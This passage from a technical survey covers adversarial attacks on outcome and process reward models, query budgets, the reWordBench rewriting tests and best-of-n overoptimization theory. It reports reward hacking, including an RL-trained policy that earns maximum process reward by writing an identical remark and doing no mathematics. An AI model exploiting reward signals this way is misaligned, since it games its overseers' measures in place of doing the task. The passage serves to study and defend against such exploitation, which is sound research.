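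The researchers compared Adv-RM with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and StyleAdv, which rewrites a response in another style. They also ran ordinary RL for three times as many steps as it took to reach the best policy. On 128 test prompts with the synthetic gold reward, Adv-RM met the strict definition of success every time, the long RL run met it 1.3% of the time, and the two editing methods never did. Under the looser definition, TextFooler succeeded 18.8% of the time.

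These zeros are weak evidence that the reward model withstands edits. Synonym swaps leave most responses about as good as before, so they rarely lower gold reward enough to meet the strict definition, regardless of how the reward model scores them.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models: a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Human annotators judged 50 pairs of responses for each method, and two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged 128.

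| Reward model | TextFooler, human judges | Long RL run, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The two Nemotron models look equally vulnerable when human annotators are the judges. When Llama 405B is the judge, the 70B model looks far more robust than the 340B model, although the attack method and budget are the same. TextFooler's result against Skywork also depended on the judge. It was 56% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 2% according to Llama 405B. The researchers note that adversarial responses may also fool the judges, which would make success rates too low.

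The budgets for the editing methods are not entirely clear. The main text gives the 50 attempts per prompt mentioned earlier, but an appendix gives 100 for TextFooler.

Adv-RM's budget of four responses doesn't include the training of the attacker. The published settings for that training are a batch size of 64 and four responses per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, each training step produces 256 responses and requires 512 scores, half of them from the target. Readers can't calculate the total because the settings don't include the number of steps. Training the attacker took about 12 hours on 16 A100 processors, or about 192 processor-hours, the same as the researchers' ordinary RLHF policy training.

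### Three kinds of attack on process reward models

Process reward models score each step of reasoning instead of the whole response. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three of them on mathematics with fixed edits, a gradient-based search and RL. They describe these as levels of increasing pressure, but each level has its own unit and covers a different set of texts.

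The fixed edits involved no search. GPT-4o rewrote solutions. Some edits preserved the reasoning, such as rephrasing a step, and others damaged it, such as adding a false assumption. Rephrasing lowered scores by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An added false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 but the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's by only 0.15.

The results for another edit, pairing a solution with the wrong question, are inconsistent. According to the paper's discussion, Skywork detects the mismatch and Qwen mostly doesn't, but the paper's table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

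The gradient search ran for 1,000 iterations on eight flawed solutions, adding 1, 50 or 100 tokens. The researchers then tested the same tokens on eight solutions to other problems. For the RL level, they trained a small language model on competition problems with the process reward model's score as its only reward.

| Process reward model | Average score change from rephrasing | Average score on new problems, before and after adding 100 tokens | RL: reward reached | RL: correct answers |
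|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | not tested | 0.305 → 0.924 | above 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Skywork 7B | −0.02 | 0.320 → 0.377 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 7B | −0.01 | 0.287 → 0.245 | 1.0 | 0% |

Only Qwen was tested at all three levels. The gradient search failed against it, since the added tokens lowered its scores, but under RL the reward it gave reached the maximum within 100 steps. The trained policy wrote the same opening remark for every problem and did no mathematics.

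Qwen scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the gradient search failed because tokens that raised one step's score lowered the scores of others. They attribute the collapse under RL to Qwen's objective, which is to penalize wrong steps rather than detect progress, so a policy that makes no mathematical claims avoids the penalty. The two searches also had different rules, since the gradient search could only add tokens to the flawed solution, while the RL policy could leave out every step that might contain a mistake. Deleting a whole solution takes many edits, and raising the limit on added tokens would not have allowed it. A stronger gradient search under the same rules might therefore not have revealed the problem.

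In a gradient search, "one token" can also mean either a real token or a single vector in the space where the reward model represents tokens. The researchers first optimized a vector without requiring it to match a real token, so it wasn't an edit that anyone could type into a text. This vector substantially raised the smaller Skywork model's scores. When they required a real token, the average score on new problems rose by only 0.03.

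### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Some tests limit changes in meaning instead of the number of edits. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 fixed transformations to RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A robust reward model should still score the better response higher after the same change to both. The test involves no search and uses the same transformed texts for every reward model, so it needs only two scores for each transformed pair.

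Edit distance is a poor guide to how severe these transformations are. One deletes a single word from the response, which can change its meaning. Another swaps neighbouring letters in half the words, so a 200-word response has around 100 misspellings, but people can still read it. Paraphrasing may change almost every word while keeping the meaning.

All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy, in some cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. On mathematics problems, changing how the responses presented their final answers cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. In the original data, correct responses always used one format and incorrect responses another, and the reward models had apparently learned to favour the format of the correct ones. Among the seven models that score responses directly, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18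 of the 28 transformations.

Some transformations changed the scores considerably without changing which response won. RL uses the scores themselves, so errors that a ranking test misses could still affect a policy. Wu and colleagues also expect that attacks designed for a specific reward model would do more damage than their fixed transformations. A good result on reWordBench is therefore only weak evidence that a reward model would withstand a search for attacks.

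### What a query count leaves out

The queries used to prepare the attacker are often the largest omission from a query count. The attack by Zhang and colleagues scores 64 × 8 = 512 responses per training step, so 100 steps of training would use 51,200 queries. That would be 512 queries per prompt if the attacker were used on 100 prompts, but about 5 if it were used on 10,000. Searching separately for each text requires no such preparation, so which method appears to use fewer queries can depend on how many texts the study attacks.

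Queries to other models may also go uncounted. The attacker in Adv-RM uses a second reward model to identify responses that are probably bad. Hu and colleagues use a language model to propose 24 edits at a time, giving it the correct answer and the results of earlier proposals. They count only calls to Jev towards their budgets. The searches made just over a million of these calls, 62% of them for character edits.

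An attack developed on one model may work on another with no further search. The altered questions that Hu and colleagues found for Jev also changed 34.0% to 51.7% of correct decisions on eight open models. An attacker who started with those questions would need only one query per question, but finding them took a million queries to Jev. Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM's attacks transferred much less, with weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This may be because a persuasive but invalid argument can mislead many models, whereas Adv-RM looks for responses on which two reward models disagree.

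Queries also differ greatly in how much information they return. The attacker in *LBA* sees only a label, while the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study sees a score. An attacker with access to gradients can use a single calculation to roughly estimate how each of the 10 million one-token substitutions would change the score. The search by Tiwari and colleagues evaluated its eight solutions up to 1,000 times each, and a search with 8,000 queries but no gradients would probably have found much less.

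Some queries may also be worse for the attacker than others, for example because they trigger a review of the attacker's account. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives such queries to image classifiers more weight and adds up the weights instead of counting all queries equally.

### Whether small-edit attacks matter for training

One objection to these tests is that a policy in training writes its own responses and would never come across most of the texts that an attacker finds. This is partly right. Wang and colleagues scored 307,200 responses in their RL runs. If each response had one chance to include a particular one-in-a-million token, that token would have about a one-in-four chance of appearing at all. RL can't reinforce a token that the policy never writes, even if the 13.8 nats needed to make it certain is well within the KL divergence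 that the run reaches.

Adv-RM's results support the objection too. Tripling the length of ordinary RL training produced very few responses that met the strict definition of a successful attack, and the responses were often good apart from minor quirks such as excessive formatting. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found doesn't contradict this, because their mapping made gibberish common from the start, which left plenty of it for RL to reinforce.

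The objection is much weaker for changes in wording and format, which a policy makes all the time. After training a policy against the smaller Skywork process reward model, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from RL. In the fixed-edit tests, rephrasing had hardly affected the larger Skywork model's scores. That may be partly because the two models differ, but also because those solutions hadn't been optimized. A test that rephrases ordinary responses could therefore miss a preference for certain wording that only a trained policy exploits.

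The 43% is only a rough measure of style. When text is selected for a high score, part of that score is probably due to luck, and the text will tend to lose that part when the wording changes. Rephrasing may also have altered some of the reasoning.

Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that robustness to rewording helps in training. They trained a reward model to score a response and its paraphrase similarly by adding the squared difference between the two scores to the training loss. On ordinary chat responses, the transformations lowered this model's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for a reward model without the extra term. The model with the extra term was slightly less accurate on the original pairs, at 90.5% compared with 93.6%.

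They then used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses and to fine-tune a policy on the selected responses. Outputs obtained with the paraphrase-consistent model won up to 59% of comparisons. This advantage is modest, and it was measured under modest optimization pressure, since best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the training paraphrases and judged the outputs, so the reward model may have learned some of the judge's preferences.

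Bukharin and colleagues report a larger benefit from training on attacks. They added about 1,000 Adv-RM responses to the preference data as bad examples, which produced the hardened reward models mentioned earlier and allowed longer RL runs. In the experiment with a synthetic gold reward, the best policy was only slightly better than before, and most of the benefit was that gold reward didn't fall after reaching its peak. A trained policy wrote these attacks as whole responses, so the result supports using attacks to improve reward models but doesn't show that small edits would work as well.

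## Side-by-side tests in which the ranking depends on the budget

The reward model that performs best at one budget isn't necessarily the best at another. Under best-of-n, a reward model with a rare flaw can lead at 16 samples and trail badly at 64. Researchers have measured rankings that differ between best-of-n and RL, but the evidence that the ranking of real reward models changes as n grows is much weaker.

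### One curve for every sample budget

Gui and colleagues describe a reward model by a curve Q(u), the average gold reward of reference responses at quantile u of the proxy scores. Best-of-n returns a response at quantile u with density n u^(n−1), so its average gold reward is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

An extra sample changes this average by

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra sample changes which sample is selected only if it outscores all the earlier ones. The chance that the first n samples fall below quantile u is uⁿ, and the chance that the next one lands above it is 1 − u. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so at n = 64 the effect of an extra sample depends mainly on the curve around the 98.5th percentile.

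Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't have more turning points than Q(u). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or falls from the start. In both cases, the best budget is the first n at which another sample doesn't help.

The same argument limits how often the ranking of two reward models can change. On the same prompts and reference policy, both Q curves have the same average, because neither reward model has any influence at n = 1. The curves must therefore cross at least once unless they are identical. If they cross only once, one reward model leads at every n above 1, so the ranking can change at a larger n only if they cross at least twice.

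### Two reward models that swap places

Suppose gold reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Under model A, the share of correct responses rises steadily with the proxy score:

Q = 0.3 + 0.4u.

Model B separates good from bad responses more sharply, except that it gives its highest scores to responses that are usually wrong:

Q = 0.107 + 0.8u below the 99th percentile, and 0.2 above it.

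Putting these curves into the integral gives

V_A = 0.3 + 0.4n/(n + 1)

V_B = 0.107 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.8 × n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 0.688 | 0.689 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

B leads from n = 2 to n = 32, and A leads from n = 33 onwards. B does best at n = 10. From n = 83, selecting with B is worse than choosing a response at random.

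A standard accuracy test would favour B. If every prompt has these curves, B scores a correct response above an incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 63% for A. The flaw affects too few responses to lower B's accuracy much, and it has little effect at small budgets. If B's line continued to the top instead of dropping, V would be 0.03 higher at n = 4 but 0.33 higher at n = 64. This fits the earlier rule that a flaw in the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until n approaches 1/δ, which is 100 here.

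Testing with a larger n can't fully solve the problem. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve and any largest tested budget, there is another curve that gives almost the same results up to that budget but eventually falls back to the average of random selection.

### Which errors cause a fall at large n

Whether gold reward falls depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues analyse a proxy score equal to a bounded gold reward plus an independent error. A very high score could come from a good response or from a large error. If errors become rare quickly enough as their size increases, nearly all of the highest scores belong to good responses.

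The limits are easy to calculate when half the responses are correct and being correct adds one point to the score:

| Error | Correct among the very highest scores | Gold reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | keeps rising |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | rises, then levels off |
| Student-t | 50% | rises, then falls back |
| Normal, but more variable for incorrect responses | 0% | ends below random selection |

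A Laplace distribution has tails that fall off exponentially. Each extra point of error reduces its likelihood by the same factor, so the odds that a top-scoring response is correct stop improving at e, or about 2.7, to 1. A Student-t distribution resembles a normal distribution but has heavy tails. Very large errors of slightly different sizes are almost equally likely, so an extreme score gives almost no information about correctness.

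The last row shows that failure doesn't require heavy tails. If scores vary more for incorrect responses than for correct ones, incorrect responses eventually make up most of the top scorers as the budget grows, even if correct responses score higher on average.

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions on 162 combinations of error type, distribution of gold reward, and correlation between proxy and gold reward, simulating 20,000 sets of 512 responses for each. Their main analysis covers the 54 combinations in which gold reward was spread evenly over a fixed range. They found 24 statistically supported falls in this group, all with the four heaviest-tailed of the six Student-t distributions and none with normal or Laplace errors.

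A higher correlation delayed the fall in gold reward but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss at n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of gold reward. With a lighter-tailed error and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128, so a test that stopped at n = 64 would have shown only improvement. With the lightest-tailed Student-t errors, gold reward was still rising at n = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually returns to the average.

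In another set of simulations, poor responses had noisier scores. One of these reward models ranked pairs correctly 82.8% of the time, yet gold reward peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.60 standard deviations. These experiments measure the drop in gold reward for each reward model separately, so they show how a ranking could change but don't compare the reward models at each budget.

### How often real reward models fail

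For a test with real reward models, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and in a larger set of grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the answers with and without the question. Of the 16 combinations of problem set, reward model, and whether the question was included, one showed a statistically supported fall.

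In a test of Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 without the question, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). With the question included, accuracy peaked at n = 64, and the later fall of 0.5 points could have been noise. The top 1% of answers were correct 5.4 points more often than average with the question and 3.1 points less often without it.

The input format also contributed to the fall, because the version without a question presented the answer as if the user had written it. Replacing the question with a placeholder while keeping the usual chat format reduced the fall to 0.8 points, again within the range of noise. The input format can therefore affect the budget at which the same reward model appears to fail.

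Gui and colleagues then used public data from PPE, a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The five tasks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. Four language models wrote 32 responses per prompt, and the researchers analysed the scores from 13 learned reward models on each task, for a total of 65 task and reward model pairs.

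With K labelled responses sorted from lowest to highest score, the chance that the best of n drawn from them is the j-th lowest is

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n).

Weighting the gold rewards by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of V for every n up to K. One set of 32 responses is therefore enough to estimate the whole curve up to n = 32, without a new sample for each budget.

In six of the 65 pairs, the top eighth of responses was correct less often than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems:

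| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus had a statistically supported rise and then fall in performance as n increased. Four of the others did best at n = 1, so selecting by their scores made results worse at every larger budget tested. The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to contain valid Python and an explanatory comment for the required function.

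Gui and colleagues don't report any swaps between reward models, but Eurus and Skywork may swap places between n = 2 and n = 32 in their results. If ranking accuracy counts every pair of one correct and one incorrect program equally, best-of-2 can gain at most about half a point for each point of accuracy above 50%. Eurus would then lead Skywork by up to 1.2 points at n = 2 and trail it by 0.4 to 1.6 points at n = 32. Each estimated loss is uncertain by roughly 4 points either way, so this is not good evidence of a reversal.

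The researchers also split the prompts in half, used one half to choose a cap on n, and measured its benefit on the other. For the six failing pairs, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over always using n = 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the new measure at predicting where a cap would help. Real reward models with bad top scores were mostly poor at ranking in general, unlike model B.

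The conclusion that failures are rare applies only up to n = 32, where A and B are almost tied. A test of this size would have detected B's fall from its peak but missed A's later advantage. The restriction to code also has exceptions. In one half-and-half split, a cap helped on science questions, and one science pair failed when the researchers examined the top sixteenth of responses instead of the top eighth.

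### A single score for overoptimization

One way to avoid choosing a budget is to summarize the whole curve. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did this for 14 open reward models on mathematics problems. They drew up to 1,024 responses per problem, or 5.93 nats by the usual formula, and fitted the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues to the results. Their degree of overoptimization is

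γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of KL, f is the curve for the gold reward and g is the curve for the reward model under test. One version takes the best-performing reward model as gold, and another uses correctness.

The curves plot the gold reward of selected responses, so γ appears to measure how much of the attainable gain is lost by selecting with a reward model. It is 0 when selecting with the reward model works as well as selecting with the gold reward, and 1 when selection gains nothing. A reward model that assigned random scores would have a γ of about 1 even though gold reward never fell, so a high γ can reflect ordinary inaccuracy instead of overoptimization.

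Averaging over budgets also hides where the ranking changes, and which model has the higher average can depend on the unit. If every n from 1 to 64 has equal weight, model A averages 0.677 and model B averages 0.673. If every part of the √KL range has equal weight, B is ahead by about 0.05. The results differ because A leads when n is above 32, which covers half the values of n but only 11% of the √KL range.

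Kim and colleagues compared γ with accuracy after best-of-64 and after PPO. Differences in γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results and were also strongly related to best-of-64 results. The best-of-64 comparison on MATH-500 isn't independent, because they calculated γ from the same problems and n = 64 is a point on the same curve. Their second problem set, from the Chinese college entrance exam, is a fairer test.

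Measuring γ took over 500,000 responses per reward model, so the paper looked for tests that needed fewer. Scores on a test based on RewardBench, which compares human solutions with wrong answers from GPT-4, explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one policy. Scores on a test with three correct and three incorrect responses from varied language models explained 94%. This test gave credit only if every correct response outscored every incorrect one.

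That strict scoring rule predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. This makes sense because one high-scoring wrong response can spoil a best-of-n selection, while PPO learns from differences among many responses. The designs that best predicted γ weren't the best predictors of PPO results, but the comparison used only about ten reward models per policy, so small differences in correlation are weak evidence.

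RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) relates accuracy on several skills to performance under both best-of-n and RLHF. PPE tests which measurements of a reward model predict results after RLHF. However, a single benchmark score gives only one ranking of reward models, so it can't match two outcomes that rank them differently.

### When best-of-n and RL disagree

Kim and colleagues' results for individual reward models include several cases in which the ranking changes with the budget. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved with either MetaMATH-Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B as the policy.

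| Reward model | Mistral, best-of-64 | Mistral, PPO | Llama, best-of-64 | Llama, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 PRM 7B | 56.2 | 29.4 | 55.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM 7B | 52.8 | 30.2 | 52.8 | not tested |
| InternLM2 7B | 46.0 | 29.4 | 45.2 | 28.9 |
| Skywork Reward 8B | 39.4 | 28.8 | 38.2 | 28.5 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 37.8 | 27.2 | 32.8 | 28.2 |
| Eurus 7B | 35.6 | 29.2 | 38.4 | 27.2 |

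Skywork-o1 ranks above Qwen under best-of-64 but below it under PPO. Among the ten reward models tested with both methods using the Mistral policy, six of the 45 pairs change order and one ties under PPO. With the Llama policy, six of 36 pairs change order.

Many of these changes may be noise. The published results have no error bars, and the PPO scores with Mistral span only 4.2 points. Qwen's lead of 0.8 points is four problems out of 500. Eurus ranks higher under PPO than under best-of-64 with the Mistral policy but lower with Llama, so it has no consistent advantage under either method.

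The two methods also differ in more than their budgets. Best-of-64 picks the best of 64 answers, while the PPO runs made two passes through 30,000 problems, with one KL penalty weight for each policy. Matching these training settings doesn't ensure that the runs reached the same KL divergence. The best PPO policy solved only 30.2% of problems, so these runs may not have put much pressure on the reward models.

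In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence. They compressed the differences between a gold reward model's scores without changing their order. The compressed model still ranks every pair of responses correctly, so under best-of-n it selects the same responses as the gold reward, and no reward model can beat it at any n. Under RL, however, it raised gold reward more slowly than proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly.

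The reason is reward variance, which measures how much the scores of a policy's likely responses differ. When the scores are close together, policy-gradient updates are small. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance falls, the training time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. On a common scale, the compressed reward model had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies.

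A less accurate reward model can also rank higher when training is short. During the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy raised gold reward more than optimizing gold reward directly did. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under proxies and sometimes fell. These results are averages over three runs.

In a comparison of four public reward models, the one that gave the largest increase in gold reward also changed with the starting policy.

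### Three ways to match budgets

A fair comparison has to hold something constant, and the choice of what to hold constant can determine which reward model ranks first. In ordinary best-of-n without tied scores, using the same number of samples gives every reward model the same KL. It also means the same number of queries, unless a reward model combines several scorers.

Suppose model A is a single scorer and model B is an ensemble of five. With 64 queries per prompt, A can select from 64 responses but B from only 12. The smaller budget keeps B near its peak true reward, so B ranks higher. Matching the models by proxy gain can also give B fewer samples. If A's scores are normally distributed, 64 samples raise the proxy reward by 2.34 standard deviations. If B's scores follow an exponential distribution, it reaches the same gain in about 15 samples.

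| What both reward models share | Samples for A | Samples for B | Gold reward, A | Gold reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 3.17 nats, no ties | 64 | 64 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 64 queries, B an ensemble of five | 64 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Proxy gain of 2.34 standard deviations | 64 | about 15 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Giving each reward model the same number of queries is suitable for comparing compute use. In RL with a fixed batch size, it also means the same number of training steps, which favours high-variance reward models because their policies learn faster. A low-variance reward model can then look robust only because its policy hasn't yet moved far enough to exploit the reward model's errors.

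**Equal KL** removes that difference in speed. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL, so this rule tends to favour them. The rule can also penalize runs whose wording drifted for reasons unrelated to reward. Under best-of-n, it gives extra samples to reward models with many ties. In the earlier example, where 1 in 1,000 responses has the flaw, the pass-or-fail scorer needs 1,000 samples to reach 3.71 nats, while a scorer without ties needs about 110.

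**Equal proxy gain** stops each search after the same increase in score. When the increase is measured in standard deviations, this favours reward models with long upper tails, because their searches reach it in fewer samples. Stretching the top of a reward model's scores can therefore change its result without changing how it ranks responses.

If the score equals gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error, comparing reward models at equal proxy gain instead favours the accurate ones. Suppose gold reward is also normally distributed, and two reward models have correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 with it. At a proxy gain of two gold standard deviations, their gold gains are 1.62 and 0.72. The ratio is 2.25, compared with 1.5 if both use the same number of samples. None of the comparisons by Gui, Kim or Razin and their colleagues matched reward models by proxy gain, so these effects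 are calculated rather than measured.

### What a comparison has to report

A ranking should come with each reward model's gold reward at several budgets, including some above the intended one. A report that gave results only at n = 16 would rank A and B in the opposite order from one that gave them only at n = 64. The largest budget tested should also be stated, because a gold reward curve that is still rising at n = 32 is weak evidence of what happens at n = 1,000.

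A study should state which quantity it matched and give enough detail to calculate the others. For best-of-n, it should report the number of samples and scorers, how often scores tie, and whether it measured the KL or took it from the formula. For RL, it should report the number of steps, the prompts and responses in each batch, the penalty weight and the KL actually reached. If it compares methods by proxy gain, it should also report the score scale and distribution.

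Readers need to know the reference policy, the prompts and the input format. On MBPP+, the responses that Eurus scored in the top eighth were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. Combining the two models' responses gives a result for that mixture, which may not apply to either policy alone.

A side-by-side test should report the uncertainty of the difference between two reward models on the same prompts at each budget. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) does this for language models with different limits on response length. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS had the highest accuracy at 4,096. A paired test, which uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't, supported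 GPT-OSS's lead over the runner-up. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS led by 51% to 50% at 4,096 tokens, but the same test showed that this difference could easily be due to chance.

The data used to choose a budget should be separate from the data used to report its benefit. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck, so a reward model measured at its own best n will look better than it is. Gui and colleagues avoid this by choosing the cap on one half of the prompts and testing it on the other. A comparison of reward models could do the same and report each model at both its chosen cap and a shared budget.
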